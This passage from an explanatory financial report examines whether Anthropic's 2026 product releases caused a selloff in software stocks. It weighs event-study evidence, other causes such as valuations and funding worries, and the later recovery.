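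Abnormal returns depend heavily on the benchmark. Against the software index, which fell 4%, FactSet's abnormal return is −6.5% and Microsoft's is +1.1%, assuming a β of 1 for both companies. Microsoft underperformed the market but outperformed the software index.

An event study also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. OpenAI released a new coding model on the same day as Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, one of the security companies whose shares fell in late February, had cut its profit forecast that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*.

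#### A study of 31 companies

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's announcements about modernizing old software. The sample had eight companies that maintain or replace such software (including IBM, Accenture and Oracle), sixteen banks, insurers and other financial firms that may depend on it, and seven software and infrastructure companies as the benchmark. Gong estimated each share's normal behavior using data from roughly 120 to 20 trading days before each event, then added up its abnormal returns from the day before the event to the day after.

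| Event | Companies that service old systems | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January, Anthropic announcement about service delivery | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February, market reaction to the COBOL news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March, Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The February result for the service companies is over four times its standard error of 1.4 points. That probably overstates how certain the result is, because the share prices of eight companies in one industry tend to move together. IBM's 13.2% fall during the three-day window also accounts for about a quarter of the 6.4% average.

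Financial firms' shares also did worse than the benchmark, which is puzzling because cheaper COBOL upgrades should save banks money. Investors may have worried about the disruption of changing systems, or something else may have hurt financial shares that week. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

Gong's study is reasonable evidence that investors marked down companies that sell upgrades of old systems. It can't test Semafor's claim about software shares in general, because its benchmark is made up of software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe. If every software company had fallen by 5%, their abnormal returns would have averaged zero. The study also leaves out the release of the Cowork plug-ins, which came between its first two event dates.

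*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers many more events, 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares with high exposure to AI did better than those with low exposure in the days around a release. So investors seem to revalue companies when a new model appears, but this comparison doesn't look at software vendors separately either.

### Other reasons for the selloff

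A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can drop without any change in current sales. Suppose a company will pay out $1 a share next year, and its payouts then grow at a steady rate g. An investor who wants a yearly return of r will pay

price = $1 ÷ (r − g)

- With a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, the price is $25.
- If fear of AI lowers expected growth to 4%, the price is $20.
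- If growth stays at 5% but investors want a return of 10%, the price is also $20.

The share loses 20% in both cases, and nobody can tell from the price alone whether AI was the reason.

Higher interest rates raise the return investors want. They caused the software selloff of 2022, when shares fell nearly 40%, according to Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026). Rates are a less convincing explanation for the 2026 selloff, because they should have hurt other fast-growing companies too. Instead, investors moved into AI chip makers and energy while the wider market held steady, according to Stocktwits' *IGV ETF Logs Worst Quarter Since 2008 Crisis*, which covers a fund that many investors use to track software shares.

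The timing of the fall is a better argument against attributing all of it to Anthropic. According to Baker Boyer, software shares peaked in October 2025, about three months before Cowork came out. BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) describes investors moving out of large American companies and growth stocks late that year. In April, Chanana's *Software selloff* (2026) listed fear of AI as one of three causes, along with a sharp reset of valuations and worries about funding, including private lenders' exposure to software businesses.

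Some of the companies in the table were already in trouble. Thomson Reuters shares were down almost 50% over twelve months, and an analyst had cut their target price from C$300 to C$190 earlier in the week of the plug-in selloff, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, acknowledged that readers might find it "pointless" to blame a market rout on a single trigger.

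These causes explain the long slide better than they explain individual days. Tighter funding wouldn't explain why IBM's shares fell 13% on the day investors read about COBOL. But even the 4% fall on 3 February, the most famous of those days, was only roughly a seventh of the more than 26% that the S&P index Jose follows lost between late January and its April low.

### Analysts' doubts and the recovery

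Many people in the industry thought investors had overreacted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that specialized products, data and their own use of AI would protect older software companies, according to *Anthropic releases AI upgrade as market punishes software stocks*. Nvidia's business depends on AI spending by all kinds of companies, so Huang had an interest in saying that they could all prosper. Stocktwits reported that Barclays, which had less at stake, said the selloff in security stocks "seems incongruent" because Claude Code Security didn't compete with any company the bank covered.

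*Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, by the research firm Forrester, described the market's reaction as both accurate and overreaching, and JFrog's fall as the clearest signal.

CNN (2026) cited the precedent of Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, efficient models, but was worth $5 trillion by October of that year.

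Software share prices reached their low point in April. On the 9th, the iShares software fund closed at its lowest since November 2023, down more than 27% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (2026). An index of SaaS companies alone was down almost 40%. The losses extended beyond the largest companies, since an index that gives 153 business-software companies equal weight had fallen 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026).

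Most of the recovery came in the summer. Jose reports that from July to September the S&P 500 software and services index had its biggest quarterly gain since 2020. On 6 October it was up 5% for the year and at its highest level since November 2025. A week later, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that one software fund was 41% above its April level.

Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell after the release of Claude Code Security, but by October both had more than doubled for the year. Companies were spending heavily to protect themselves as AI spread, which increased demand for the products that investors had expected Anthropic's tool to replace.

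The autumn was harder on SaaS companies. Salesforce shares fell 16% in one week in November, and ServiceNow shares were down almost 43% since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) linked investors' nervousness that month to trouble elsewhere in technology, especially at Nvidia. Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026) reported that Salesforce shares fell again after the company announced strong quarterly results but a weak forecast on 2 December.

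After these falls, the index's 5% gain in October is a poor guide to where software shares stood in early December. That gain was also an average across very different companies. ServiceNow's loss suggests that investors were still worried about some SaaS companies, even after they had stopped worrying about software as a whole.

### Falling shares and spending on Claude

Investors sold software shares because of what they thought AI might do to profits over many years. The software index lost $285 billion on 3 February, about twenty times the $14 billion run rate that Anthropic announced nine days later. None of these price falls shows that a customer moved money from a software vendor to Anthropic.

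The vendors' results show little sign of customers leaving in the first half of the year. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* reports that analysts' short-term forecasts for American software companies' earnings growth rose throughout February, during the selloff. Expected growth for 2026 then rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by early October, according to Jose. Advisorpedia's *Anthropic keeps coming for Wall Street* reports that Thomson Reuters increased its revenue by 10% in the first quarter and kept its outlook for the year.

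AI even brought some of these companies extra business. Moody's and S&P Global, whose shares fell after the release of Opus 4.6, earn fees for rating new debt. Both told investors that borrowing to build AI infrastructure had increased those fees, according to The Information.

Anthropic's revenue and software share prices also rose together in the third quarter, when software shares had their best quarter in six years. Anthropic's growth slowed that summer, but OpenAI's sped up, so a retreat from AI can't explain the rally.

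Large firms change software slowly, so losses could take years to show, and good results don't yet prove the fears wrong. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat to software vendors.

Software share prices are weak evidence about Anthropic's sales. The biggest wave of selling followed the plug-ins for Cowork, which probably contributed little to the $47 billion. Programmers contributed the most, and they were often paying for something new. The falls also don't help rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because investors who expected a software vendor to lose customers would have sold its shares whether they thought the money was going to Claude Code or to Codex.
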